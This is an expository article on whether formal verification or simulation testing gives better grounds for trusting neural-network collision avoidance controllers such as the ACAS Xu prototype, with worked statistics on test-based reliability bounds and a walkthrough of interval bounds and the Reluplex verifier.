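# Verification evidence and test performance as grounds for trusting neural controllers in safety-critical systems

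## Neural collision avoidance controllers and the case for verifying them

A neural controller is a neural network whose output determines what a physical system does next, such as how hard a car brakes or which way an aircraft turns. When a wrong output can kill people, engineers need grounds for relying on the network before they install it. They can test it by running it through many simulated or real situations and counting the failures. They can also verify it by proving mathematically that a stated property holds for every input in a stated range. Researchers have done both at length on small networks that stand in for the decision tables of ACAS X, a family of airborne collision avoidance systems.

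### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

An airborne collision avoidance system is a backup for when air traffic control and the pilots' visual lookout have failed to keep two aircraft apart. The established system, TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates their range, bearing and altitude. If an aircraft appears to be a threat, the crew hears "Traffic, Traffic". If a manoeuvre becomes necessary, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as an order to climb or descend. Regulators worldwide require TCAS on all large passenger and cargo aircraft.

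TCAS chooses its advisories using hand-written rules. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how the rules extend both flight paths in straight lines, estimate when and how closely the aircraft will pass, and choose the vertical direction that gives more separation, assuming the pilot obeys after five seconds. This assumption failed over Überlingen in 2002, when one pilot followed the air traffic controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was ordering a climb. The other crew was following a TCAS advisory to descend, which the rules did not reverse, and the two aircraft collided.

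The designers of ACAS X model collision avoidance as a Markov decision process, a standard description of repeated choice under uncertainty, and have a computer choose the advisories. The model has states $s$ (where the two aircraft are and how they are moving), actions $a$ (the possible advisories), probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that advisory $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward $R(s,a)$. The reward includes a large penalty for a near mid-air collision, usually defined as two aircraft within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other, and small penalties for alerting the pilot at all and for reversing an earlier advisory.

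A method called dynamic programming then works out a score $Q(s,a)$ for each advisory in each state. The computer cuts the continuous range of situations into discrete states and repeats one update, the Bellman equation, until the scores settle:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The score of an advisory is its immediate reward plus the average score of the situations it may lead to, assuming the best advisory follows in each. The factor $\gamma$ discounts later rewards so that the sum converges. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe the calculation as running backwards in time. It starts at the moment of possible collision, where the score of every situation is clear, and steps back one time step at a time to the moment when the intruder first matters.

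The result is a table with a score for every advisory in every discretised state. In flight, the system estimates the state once a second, looks up the scores and issues the advisory with the best one. Because the sensors are noisy, it averages the scores over several weighted estimates of the state. When there is more than one intruder, it combines the scores for each. Averaging and combining both need the scores, so a replacement for the table has to reproduce them as well as the best advisory.

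### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xa, the version for large crewed aircraft, gives vertical advisories. ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, can also order turns. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the raw dynamic programming table for turns at hundreds of gigabytes. Keeping fewer states where scores vary smoothly cut it by a factor of 180, but that left 120 million states with five scores each, or over 2 GB. They judged that anything under 120 MB would fit the computers already on aircraft, which matters because certifying new ones is slow and expensive. Even the latest flight management computers from GE Aerospace have only 512 MB of memory, according to Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*.

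Compression methods that exploit symmetries in the table could not shrink it enough, and decision trees of up to 100 MB chose a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of states. A neural network trained to imitate the table chose a different advisory in 2% of states and took up 2.4 MB, about a thousandth of the table's size.

In many states the two best advisories have nearly equal scores, so a network can get every score almost right and still rank the wrong advisory first. To reduce these errors, Julian and colleagues used an asymmetric error measure that penalises the network more for underrating the best advisory or overrating any other. This raised agreement with the table from 72–74% to 90–94% for the turn advisories. The single large network was also fifty times slower than a table lookup. Splitting it into 45 small networks, each covering one slice of the table, made it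 about as fast as the lookup.

Those 45 networks are the ACAS Xu prototype studied in most of the verification literature. Seven variables describe an encounter between the ownship, the aircraft carrying the system, and the intruder, the aircraft the ownship must avoid.

| Variable | Meaning | Use |
|---|---|---|
| $\rho$ | distance from ownship to intruder | network input |
| $\theta$ | direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | network input |
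| $\psi$ | heading of the intruder relative to the ownship's | network input |
| $v_{\text{own}}$ | speed of the ownship | network input |
| $v_{\text{int}}$ | speed of the intruder | network input |
| $\tau$ | time until vertical separation is lost | selects the network (9 values) |
| $a_{\text{prev}}$ | previous advisory | selects the network (5 values) |

Each network takes five numbers and returns five scores, one each for clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes the networks as having six layers of 50 neurons each, or about 13,000 trained numbers per network. (Julian and colleagues give 45 neurons per layer for their own version.) In these networks the scores are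 costs, so the system selects the option with the lowest score.

All of them are ReLU networks, named after the rectified linear unit, the function that replaces a negative number with zero. Write $x_0$ for the input and $L$ for the number of hidden layers. Each layer then follows from the one before it by

$$x_{i+1} = \max(0,\; W_i x_i + b_i), \qquad i = 0, \dots, L-1$$

and the scores are $W_L x_L + b_L$. The matrices $W_i$ and vectors $b_i$ hold the trained numbers, and the maximum applies to each neuron separately. Wherever the same neurons stay at zero, the scores are a linear function of the input, so the network as a whole is a great many flat pieces joined at their edges. It has a value at every point of a continuous space, including all the points between the table's entries, where it had no training data. For a table with a nearest-neighbour rule, anyone can in principle read off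 the advisory in each cell. With a network nobody can do that by inspection.

Some of the official tables were not public, so Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, built two simplified open-source systems that others could study. HorizontalCAS, modelled on early ACAS Xu, orders turns and fixes the two aircraft's speeds at 200 and 185 ft/s. Its 40 networks compress a 40.6 MB table to 442 KB and choose the table's advisory 97.9% of the time. VerticalCAS, modelled on early ACAS Xa, orders climbs and descents. Its nine networks compress a 1.22 GB table to 103 KB and choose the table's advisory 94.9% of the time. Because each network disagrees with its table in some cases, the design work behind the table is not automatically grounds for trusting the network.

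### Tables in the standards, networks in the laboratory

The ACAS Xu standard specifies the lookup-table version of the system. The American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published it in December 2020, as DO-386 and ED-275 respectively. The algorithm volume of EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020) describes one module for climb and descend advisories and another for left and right turns, and leaves the optimisation of the tables to a separate document.

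The neural versions are research prototypes. In 2018 Julian and colleagues called the use of neural networks in safety-critical certified avionics unprecedented. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (2020), Irfan, Julian and colleagues reported that engineers had flight tested the table version of ACAS sXu, the variant for small drones, and planned to flight test a neural one. Their neural prototype of that system uses 50 networks that take up 792 KB in total. In 2026 Christensen and colleagues still described HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS as proofs of concept and certification as a future goal. These accounts don't indicate that any neural version is in service, and their evidence comes from simulation and mathematical analysis.

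### Trust and what would justify it

To trust a system is to rely on it. A remote pilot who turns right because the display shows "strong right", without rechecking the geometry, trusts the controller. The controller is trustworthy if its advisories keep aircraft apart in the conditions where it will fly. Pilots may rely on an untrustworthy controller for years if the situations it handles badly never come up, and they may ignore a trustworthy one because it alerts too often.

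Evidence also differs from reassurance. A result is evidence of safety to the extent that an unsafe controller would have been less likely to produce it. Reassurance is whatever makes people more confident, whether or not it meets that standard. Julian and colleagues, for example, simulated ten aircraft flying from random positions for 80 seconds, each following the neural policy, and all ten got past one another with at least 5,564 ft to spare. The plot of their paths is reassuring, but it shows only one run, and a network with a rare and fatal fault would very probably have passed it too. A proof can also fail to provide evidence of safety, if a dangerous controller would satisfy the proved property as well.

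Irfan and colleagues write that the opaqueness of neural networks puts their trustworthiness in question. They are asking for evidence that the networks can be trusted, and the case for verification is a claim about which kind of evidence can show this.

### The argument for verification

The argument has six premises, most of which its proponents leave partly unstated.

1. A failure anywhere in the operating conditions matters.
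2. Tests sample finitely many points of those conditions.
3. A proof covers every point of a region.
4. The proved regions cover enough of the operating conditions.
5. The proved property amounts to safety.
6. The model of the aircraft and the verification tool are right.

Therefore verification supports a degree of trust in the controller that test performance alone cannot support.

The operating conditions in premise 1 are the situations in which the system is meant to work. For the ACAS Xu prototype, Bak and Tran use the ranges from training, in which the intruder is anywhere within 60,760 ft, in any direction and on any heading, the ownship flies at 100 to 1,200 ft/s, and the intruder flies at up to 1,200 ft/s. Under premise 1, a fault anywhere in that space counts, however little of the space it occupies. Such small faults are hard to detect from an average score, because a controller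 that fails in one encounter in a million scores almost the same as one that never fails.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) notes that earlier work towards certification had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, and calls this "insufficient for proving that faulty behaviors do not exist" in a continuous network. A grid with only a hundred values for each of the five inputs would have ten billion points for each of the 45 networks, and the inputs between those points would still be untested.

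A proof has a different logical form, and premise 3 rests on that. If $P(x)$ says that the network behaves properly at input $x$, then testing establishes $P(x_1), P(x_2), \dots, P(x_n)$ for the inputs somebody tried. Verification establishes

$$P(x) \ \text{ for all } x \in R$$

where $R$ is a region, usually a box with a lower and an upper limit for each input. One of the properties that Katz and colleagues examined says that if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. "Near" and "from the left" stand for numerical ranges, and a proof of the property rules out an exception at any point inside them, tried or untried. Their tool, Reluplex, looks for an input that breaks the property and either produces one or shows that none exists.

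The argument needs premise 4 because the proof does not cover conditions outside $R$. If engineers have proved good behaviour in a tenth of the operating conditions, the other nine tenths are as uncertain as before, and by premise 1 a failure there matters just as much. Premise 4 requires the proof to cover enough of the operating conditions, not all of them, and how much is enough depends on what else protects the aircraft in the remainder.

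Premise 5 connects the mathematics to whether aircraft collide. The property about the intruder on the left is open-loop, meaning that it concerns a single run of the network. Whether the aircraft collide depends on a whole sequence, in which the network issues an advisory, both aircraft move, and the network runs again a second later on the new situation, perhaps with a different answer. A property of that sequence is called closed-loop. Julian and Kochenderfer regard the open-loop properties as sanity checks that ought to hold but do not show that the aircraft stay apart over time, and Bak and Tran make the same point. Proving that no near mid-air collision can occur is far more ambitious than proving a property of one advisory.

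Such a proof also requires assumptions about how the intruder will behave and what range of turn rates or accelerations will follow each advisory. Its conclusion holds for aircraft that move accordingly. A computer program constructs the proof over millions of separate cases, and the program may have errors. Premise 6 covers both the assumptions about motion and the possible program errors.

People made the same kind of case for ACAS X before anyone had verified a neural version of it. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014) applied formal methods to the system, arguing that they go beyond simulation studies. Katz and colleagues applied the same reasoning to neural networks in 2017. Julian and colleagues repeated it a year later, alongside their own favourable simulation results. Julian and Kochenderfer stated it most plainly in 2019, arguing that simulations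 check a finite number of encounters and so cannot guarantee that every possible encounter ends safely. In 2026, Christensen and colleagues made much the same point about finite test sets, with reference to European certification guidance.

Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, who helped design the networks, co-wrote the 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2020 papers, so the claim that good simulation results are not enough comes largely from the people who obtained those results. Irfan and colleagues say that testing a network on many inputs does increase confidence in it, but is not enough to prove the system safe.

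## What simulation testing establishes

The confidence a test record justifies depends on which encounters the testers ran, how many, and what they counted as a failure. Aviation engineers have worked on these choices since the 1980s, and the resulting evidence contributed to the regulatory approval of both TCAS and ACAS Xa.

### Encounter models and the risk ratio

Close encounters are rare in real traffic and dangerous to stage, so testers generate them from an encounter model, a probabilistic description of how aircraft move near each other. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes models built from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Analysts picked out the encounters and fitted a joint distribution to the relevant variables, which preserves dependencies such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster.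 These models often consist of two Bayesian networks, graphs that record which variables depend on which. One supplies the starting state of both aircraft, and the other supplies the changes at each time step. Sampling from them produces new encounters that resemble the recorded ones.

A simulator then flies each encounter, using further models of the sensors, the pilots and the aircraft. In the simulator that Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used on prototypes of ACAS Xa, pilots obey a first advisory after five seconds and later ones after three. Testers count the near mid-air collisions (NMACs), fly the same encounters without the system, and compare the two rates. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023) gives the ratio for ACAS X as

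$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{NMAC with the system})}{P(\text{NMAC without the system})}$$

A risk ratio below 1 means the system reduces risk overall. According to simulations that Katz, Moss and colleagues cite, TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carries it and about 62 when both carry it and respond. These factors correspond to risk ratios of roughly 0.13 and 0.016.

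A system can have a low risk ratio and still cause collisions. Suppose testers fly a million encounters with and without a system and get these results:

| Without the system | With the system | Encounters |
|---|---|---|
| NMAC | no NMAC | 950 |
| NMAC | NMAC | 50 |
| no NMAC | NMAC | 30 |
| no NMAC | no NMAC | 998,970 |

The system prevents 950 of the original 1,000 NMACs and adds 30 new ones. That leaves 80, for a risk ratio of 0.08. A passenger who knows nothing else about the flight is much safer with the system on. In the 30 new NMACs, though, the aircraft would have passed each other safely with the system off. A system that left 80 of the original NMACs unresolved and caused none would have the same risk ratio.

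*Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023), a study of how well pilots avoid aircraft they can see, splits the risk ratio into an unresolved part (0.05 in this example) and an induced part (0.03). It treats some induced near mid-air collisions as normal, but a large number as a possible sign of a hazard in the avoidance logic. Bak and Tran found an induced case in the neural ACAS Xu prototype, where the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path and the network turned it back. They cite it as an example of a problem that a good risk ratio can conceal.

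### How much a clean record is worth

Suppose that each encounter ends in an NMAC with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ encounters without a single NMAC is then $(1-p)^n$. After a clean run, testers can rule out with 95% confidence any $p$ that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The limit is where

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

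After 1.5 million simulated encounters without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 2 in a million per encounter. To lower it to one in a billion, testers need about 3 billion encounters without a failure. The bound holds only if the encounters are independent draws from the traffic the controller will meet, the simulator detects every failure, and nobody changes the controller afterwards.

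Bak and Tran report that the neural ACAS Xu prototype had an NMAC probability of about 1 in 10,000 in the original simulations, which included sensor noise and manoeuvring aircraft. Over 1.5 million equally weighted encounters, that would be around 150 NMACs, enough to estimate the rate to within about 8% (one standard error). So the simulations measured the risk fairly precisely for that mix of encounters. But as Bak and Tran point out, the rate alone doesn't show whether the NMACs came from the noise and manoeuvres or from the controller itself.

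Testers can reduce the number of runs by importance sampling. They draw encounters from a distribution $q$ that favours dangerous geometries, then weight each one by how much more or less likely it is under the realistic distribution $p$:

$$\hat{P}(\text{NMAC}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{NMAC in } x_i]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

The weights remove the bias, and the estimate converges much faster if $q$ concentrates on the encounters that end in failure. Katz, Moss and colleagues note that a suitable $q$ can be hard to choose. If testers do not suspect a particular kind of failure, they have no reason to make $q$ favour it, and may miss it just as they would with ordinary sampling.

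### From encounters to flight hours

Aviation safety requirements usually refer to flight hours. To convert a rate per encounter, engineers need two more quantities:

$$\frac{\text{collisions}}{\text{flight hour}} = \frac{\text{encounters}}{\text{flight hour}} \times P(\text{NMAC} \mid \text{encounter}) \times P(\text{collision} \mid \text{NMAC})$$

Katz, Moss and colleagues estimate the last factor at less than 0.1. The first depends on the airspace. If an aircraft has one encounter of the modelled kind every 1,000 hours, a bound of 2 in a million per encounter becomes 2 NMACs per billion flight hours. If it has one every 10 hours, the same bound becomes 200 per billion. A controller that is safe enough under tight air traffic control may therefore be inadequate in crowded, uncontrolled airspace.

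Mid-air collision rates vary widely with the operating environment. Jet transports have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours worldwide, while general aviation in the United States has about one per 4 million. These rates reflect every layer of protection, including airspace design, air traffic controllers and pilots watching for other aircraft, so neither measures the collision avoidance system alone.

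### The case against relying on tests alone

Life-critical systems have traditionally had to meet a failure probability of between one in ten million and one in a billion for missions of one to ten hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to demonstrate this by testing. A one-in-a-billion chance of failure over ten hours implies a mean time to failure of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies of the system at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

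An alternative is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on a program that failed on 98% of inputs at first and on under 0.1% after its programmers had removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

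A system could also run three versions of the program, written by separate teams, and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together only about three times in a trillion. But independence is an assumption, and confirming it at that level takes as much testing as before. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Three neural networks trained to imitate the same ACAS X table would share an obvious source of error, so the same objection would apply to a majority vote among them.

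Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini also argued in 1993 that testing cannot establish ultra-high reliability, using Bayesian reasoning. A short calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose assessors start with no view about the failure probability and treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $n$ clean encounters, they should give the next $m$ encounters a probability of

$$P(m \text{ more clean} \mid n \text{ clean}) = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

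of being clean as well. When $m = n$, this is almost exactly one half. After 1.5 million clean encounters, such assessors should regard it as a coin toss whether the next 1.5 million will also be clean.

In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that can be claimed with scientific justification "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding safety level but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

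Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, they calculate an expected test time of only 16 days. Collision avoidance partly fits this exception, because dangerous encounters are rare for any one aircraft and a computer can simulate them far faster than real time. Simulating 3 billion encounters at a millisecond each would take about 35 days. Bak and Tran repeated the 1.5 million encounters a hundred times in simplified form. The number of runs required is therefore a weaker objection to simulation than to flight testing.

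A simulated encounter tests the controller together with the models of traffic, sensors and pilots. If these models misrepresent one real encounter in a million, and the controller fails in those encounters, a simulated failure rate of one in a billion is too low by a factor of about a thousand. Running more simulations with the same models does not correct this error.

### A partial reply from Bayesian statistics

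Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how its designers built it or how similar systems performed, but they can rarely express that knowledge as a complete probability distribution. With conservative Bayesian inference, they specify only the parts they can justify. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes how the method takes the most pessimistic result across all prior distributions consistent with those parts. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) mentions an application that starts from some confidence that the system has no faults.

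Suppose assessors can justify a probability $\theta$ that the controller never fails, and nothing more. The worst case places all the remaining probability just above the failure rate $b$ that they want to rule out. After $n$ clean encounters, their confidence that the true rate is no higher than $b$ is then at least

$$\frac{\theta}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

If $\theta = 0.9$ and $b$ is one in a billion, about 750 million clean encounters raise this confidence to 95%, a quarter of what the $3/n$ rule requires. But 1.5 million clean encounters leave it at almost exactly 90%, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior.

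The method does better at predicting how the system will perform over a limited future, which *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) studies. With the same $\theta$ of 0.9, the probability that $n$ failure-free encounters will be followed by $n$ more is at least 97% for any $n$, compared with about 50% for the assessors who had no prior view. Tests add useful support here, but only to a belief that was already well founded. Failure-free tests cannot supply that foundation, though a proof about the controller might. Assessors must also define failure narrowly, since some NMACs are unavoidable whatever the controller does.

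### Dependence on the chosen encounters

Every failure probability from simulation is an average over the encounter model. The results that Lee and colleagues reproduce from official tests of TCAS and a table-based ACAS Xa show how much this can matter:

| Encounter set | Encounters | NMAC probability, TCAS | NMAC probability, ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 0.0218% | 0.0174% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 0.0436% | 0.0363% |
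| SA01 | 100,000 | 4.11% | 1.87% |

ACAS Xa does better than TCAS on all three encounter sets, which is good evidence for preferring it. However, its absolute NMAC probability is about a hundred times higher on SA01 than on LLCEM, the set sampled from the nine months of radar data. Each figure is a failure rate for a particular population of encounters, not for the system in general, and even the improvement over TCAS varies from about 17% to 54%.

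The danger is greatest when the traffic changes. Suppose a network gives a fatal advisory in situations that make up one in ten million encounters in the model. A simulation of 1.5 million encounters has an 86% chance of missing them all. If a new flight route makes those situations a thousand times more common, the network will fail once in every 10,000 real encounters, even though the network hasn't changed and the original statistics were correct.

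*Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* (2021) reports that the encounter models used in many aviation studies were not sufficient for assessing small drones below 500 ft. Researchers have since built more, including an encounter set for hovering aircraft that *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes. For new kinds of aircraft there may be too little data to fit a model, and Katz, Moss and colleagues say that developers must then rely on expert judgement.

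### Searching for failures

Testers can also look for failures deliberately. In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm controls the simulator's random events and searches for the most probable sequence that leads to an NMAC. Lee and colleagues used it to control the pilots' movements before and between advisories. The algorithm receives a large reward for an NMAC, or a penalty equal to the miss distance if the aircraft get past each other. At every step it also receives the logarithm of the probability of what happened, which favors plausible events over freakish ones. It acts only through the simulator's random number seeds, so it doesn't need access to the internals of the collision avoidance software.

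Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters for near mid-air collisions, with a prototype of ACAS Xa on both aircraft, and found them in 18. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during a pilot's five-second delay, so a crew told to climb began climbing from below the other aircraft. Others involved unusually fast turns and descents, or pilots who first moved against the advisory and then obeyed it. The team gave its results to the ACAS X developers to help them assess the remaining risk.

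The starting positions favoured conflict and the algorithm was searching for NMACs, so the 18% is not a failure rate. The other 82 encounters were not necessarily safe either, because when the search finds no NMAC, the testers can't tell whether none was possible or the algorithm missed one. Stress testing is therefore a good way to find faults in a controller, but finding none is weak evidence that none exist.

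The same team built a version that runs two systems side by side and rewards the search when one fails and the other does not. They used it to find encounters that ACAS X handled worse than TCAS. If the baseline were an aircraft with no system, the same method could in principle search directly for collisions that the system itself causes.

### A proposal for statistical certificates

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes basing the certification of neural networks on statistical testing. A public authority would first fix an acceptable failure probability $\delta$ and a domain $\varepsilon$, the range of input variations the network must tolerate. The developer would then have to show that the failure rate within $\varepsilon$ does not exceed $\delta$.

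The test uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA creates many random variations of one input within $\varepsilon$ and records the network's highest score for a wrong answer on each. If these scores are normally distributed, or can be transformed to be, RoMA uses the fitted curve to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of inputs that share a correct answer, averages the results, and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to differ from the true one.

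Levy and Perl prefer their method to formal verification. They argue that verification becomes intractable for networks beyond a few thousand neurons and requires access to the network's weights, which companies rarely disclose. Their method needs only inputs and outputs. They cite a comparison on the small ACAS Xu networks, where RoMA's estimates came within 1% of exact counts and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

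That accuracy is impressive for ordinary failure rates, but it has little bearing on the one-in-a-billion figure in the paper's automatic braking example. A method can always be within one percentage point and still be wrong by a factor of a million about an event that rare. To estimate such a rate, RoMA depends on the extreme tail of the fitted curve, about six standard deviations out, where a sample of feasible size contains almost no data to check the fit.

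Hoeffding's inequality makes the target harder still. To get a margin of one in a billion with 99% confidence, the developer would need

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 100}{2\,(10^{-9})^2} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{18}$$

sampled inputs, about 500 million times as many as a simple clean run would require for the same claim. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative. They also accept that their sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and certify an unsafe system, and that the certificate says nothing about inputs outside $\varepsilon$. The braking example has no measured results. Their separation of the political choice of $\delta$ from the technical test is useful regardless, but the proposal leaves the obstacles that Butler and Finelli described in place.

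### What tests include and proofs usually omit

Verified models of collision avoidance are usually simpler than simulated ones. Lee and colleagues attribute this to exhaustive methods being hard to scale, so analysts simplify the model or examine only part of the system. A simulator can include the complete software. Lee and colleagues tested the compiled ACAS X program, supplied by the US Federal Aviation Administration, against simulated intruders that turned, climbed and descended as real aircraft do. When Bak and Tran tried to prove the neural prototype safe, they assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with advisories and an intruder that flies straight.

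Flight tests use the actual sensors and crews. Katz, Moss and colleagues describe two campaigns in which the ACAS Xa developers flew 279 scripted encounters and used the data to correct their simulation tools and find performance problems. The flights were too few, and the aircraft too carefully separated, to demonstrate the required level of safety. A later nine-month trial across the United States led to changes in the alerts that warn crews of nearby traffic and in the algorithms that track other aircraft, where a proof about the network alone would not have revealed faults.

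Testing also estimates how likely a failure is, which matters because no collision avoidance system can prevent every collision. A fast enough intruder that manoeuvres to hit the ownship will sometimes succeed against any controller. If a model includes such intruders, a verifier can only confirm that NMACs are possible. Regulators still need to know how often NMACs will happen in ordinary traffic and whether they will be rarer than with the old system. Simulation can show both to the extent that its encounters represent that traffic.

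## Proving a property over a region of inputs

### The claim and the possible answers

A region proof shows that a network's output $f(x)$ satisfies a condition $P$ for every input $x$ in a region $R$. Katz and colleagues defined one such property for a nearby intruder on the left. The intruder is 250 to 400 ft away and 0.2 to 0.4 radians (about 11 to 23 degrees) to the left of the ownship's nose. It flies within 0.3 degrees of the opposite heading at up to 400 ft/s, while the ownship flies at 100 to 400 ft/s. These limits define $R$, and $P$ requires strong right to have the lowest of the five scores.

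A verifier is a program that searches $R$ for a counterexample, an input whose output violates $P$. It can prove that none exists, return one, or stop without an answer. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once. A proof that there are none is much harder to check, so its value depends on the method that produced it.

A method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or shows that it is false. A sound but incomplete method may fail to prove a true property. A complete method can also fail to give an answer in practice, because it may take too long to run.

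Sampling cannot soundly prove that a property holds throughout a region. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) compared tools including SobolBox, which spreads sample points evenly through the region, refines the most extreme outputs it finds, and reports the property as true if it finds no violation. Its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". In the competition's main track, the organisers counted 55 SobolBox answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with none for the winning tool.

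### A worked example

A network with two neurons is enough to show how a proof works and where it can get stuck. Let

$$f(x) = \text{relu}(x) - \text{relu}(x - 0.5), \qquad 0 \le x \le 1$$

where $\text{relu}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Up to $x = 0.5$ the second term is zero and $f(x) = x$. Beyond that point $f(x) = x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$. The true range of $f$ is therefore $[0, 0.5]$, and both $f(x) \ge 0$ and $f(x) \le 0.6$ hold everywhere in the region.

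The simplest sound method is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit. Here $\text{relu}(x)$ lies in $[0, 1]$ and $\text{relu}(x - 0.5)$ lies in $[0, 0.5]$. To get the lowest possible difference, subtract the largest second term from the smallest first term, and do the reverse for the highest. The result is

$$[0 - 0.5,\; 1 - 0] = [-0.5,\; 1]$$

These limits are correct but too wide to prove either property. The output could equal $-0.5$ only if $x$ were 0 in one term and 1 in the other, and interval arithmetic allows this because it treats the two terms as independent.

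Splitting the region at 0.5 gives tighter bounds. On the left half, the first term lies in $[0, 0.5]$ and the second is 0, so the difference lies in $[0, 0.5]$. On the right half, the first term lies in $[0.5, 1]$ and the second in $[0, 0.5]$, so the difference lies in $[0, 1]$. Neither range includes a negative value, which proves that $f(x) \ge 0$ at all of the infinitely many points between 0 and 1.

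The split also proves $f(x) \le 0.6$ on the left half, but on the right half the upper limit is still 1. Suppose we cut the right half into smaller pieces $[a, b]$. The upper limit on each piece is

$$b - (a - 0.5) = 0.5 + (b - a)$$

This bound is at most 0.6 only if the piece is no wider than 0.1, so the right half needs five pieces. Proving $f(x) \le 0.501$ would take 500 pieces, and no finite number of pieces would prove $f(x) \le 0.5$, although it is true. With several inputs, the numbers of pieces multiply, so cutting each of five inputs into ten pieces makes 100,000 boxes.

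Symbolic bounds avoid this by keeping each neuron's value as a formula in $x$ for as long as possible. On the right half, both neurons are active, meaning their inputs are not negative and pass through unchanged. The output is $x - (x - 0.5)$, and the $x$ terms cancel, leaving exactly 0.5 without further splitting.

### Reluplex

Reluplex, developed by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way to solve systems of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex adjusts variables until they satisfy every equation and inequality, or shows that this is impossible. It can't handle a ReLU directly, because a ReLU follows one linear rule when active and another when inactive. Trying both rules for every neuron in a network with 300 neurons would mean checking $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$.

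Reluplex postpones that choice. It represents each ReLU as two variables, one for the value going in and one for the value coming out, and allows them to disagree for a while. To prove $f(x) \le 0.6$ in the example, it would search for an input with an output of at least 0.6. Since $x$ is never negative, the first neuron simply passes it on. Write $b = x - 0.5$ for the second neuron's input, $c$ for its output and $y = x - c$ for the result. The search could run as follows:

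1. Simplex finds $x = 0.6$, $b = 0.1$, $c = 0$ and $y = 0.6$. All the linear conditions hold, but $c$ should equal $\text{relu}(b) = 0.1$.
2. Raising $c$ to 0.1 repairs the ReLU and lowers $y$ to 0.5, which is too small. Raising $x$ to 0.7 brings $y$ back to 0.6, but now $b = 0.2$ and $c$ is wrong again.
3. After several failed repairs, the search splits into two cases. If the neuron is inactive, then $c = 0$ and $x \le 0.5$, so $y \le 0.5$. If it is active, then $c = b$ and $y = 0.5$. Both cases rule out an output of 0.6, so the property holds.

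Katz and colleagues split on a neuron after five repairs. Between repairs, Reluplex tightens the limits on each variable, which often shows that a neuron must be active or inactive. After splits on about a tenth of the neurons, this tightening frequently determined the states of all the others. The method is sound and complete in theory, but the implementation uses rounded arithmetic, so it does not fully guarantee soundness.

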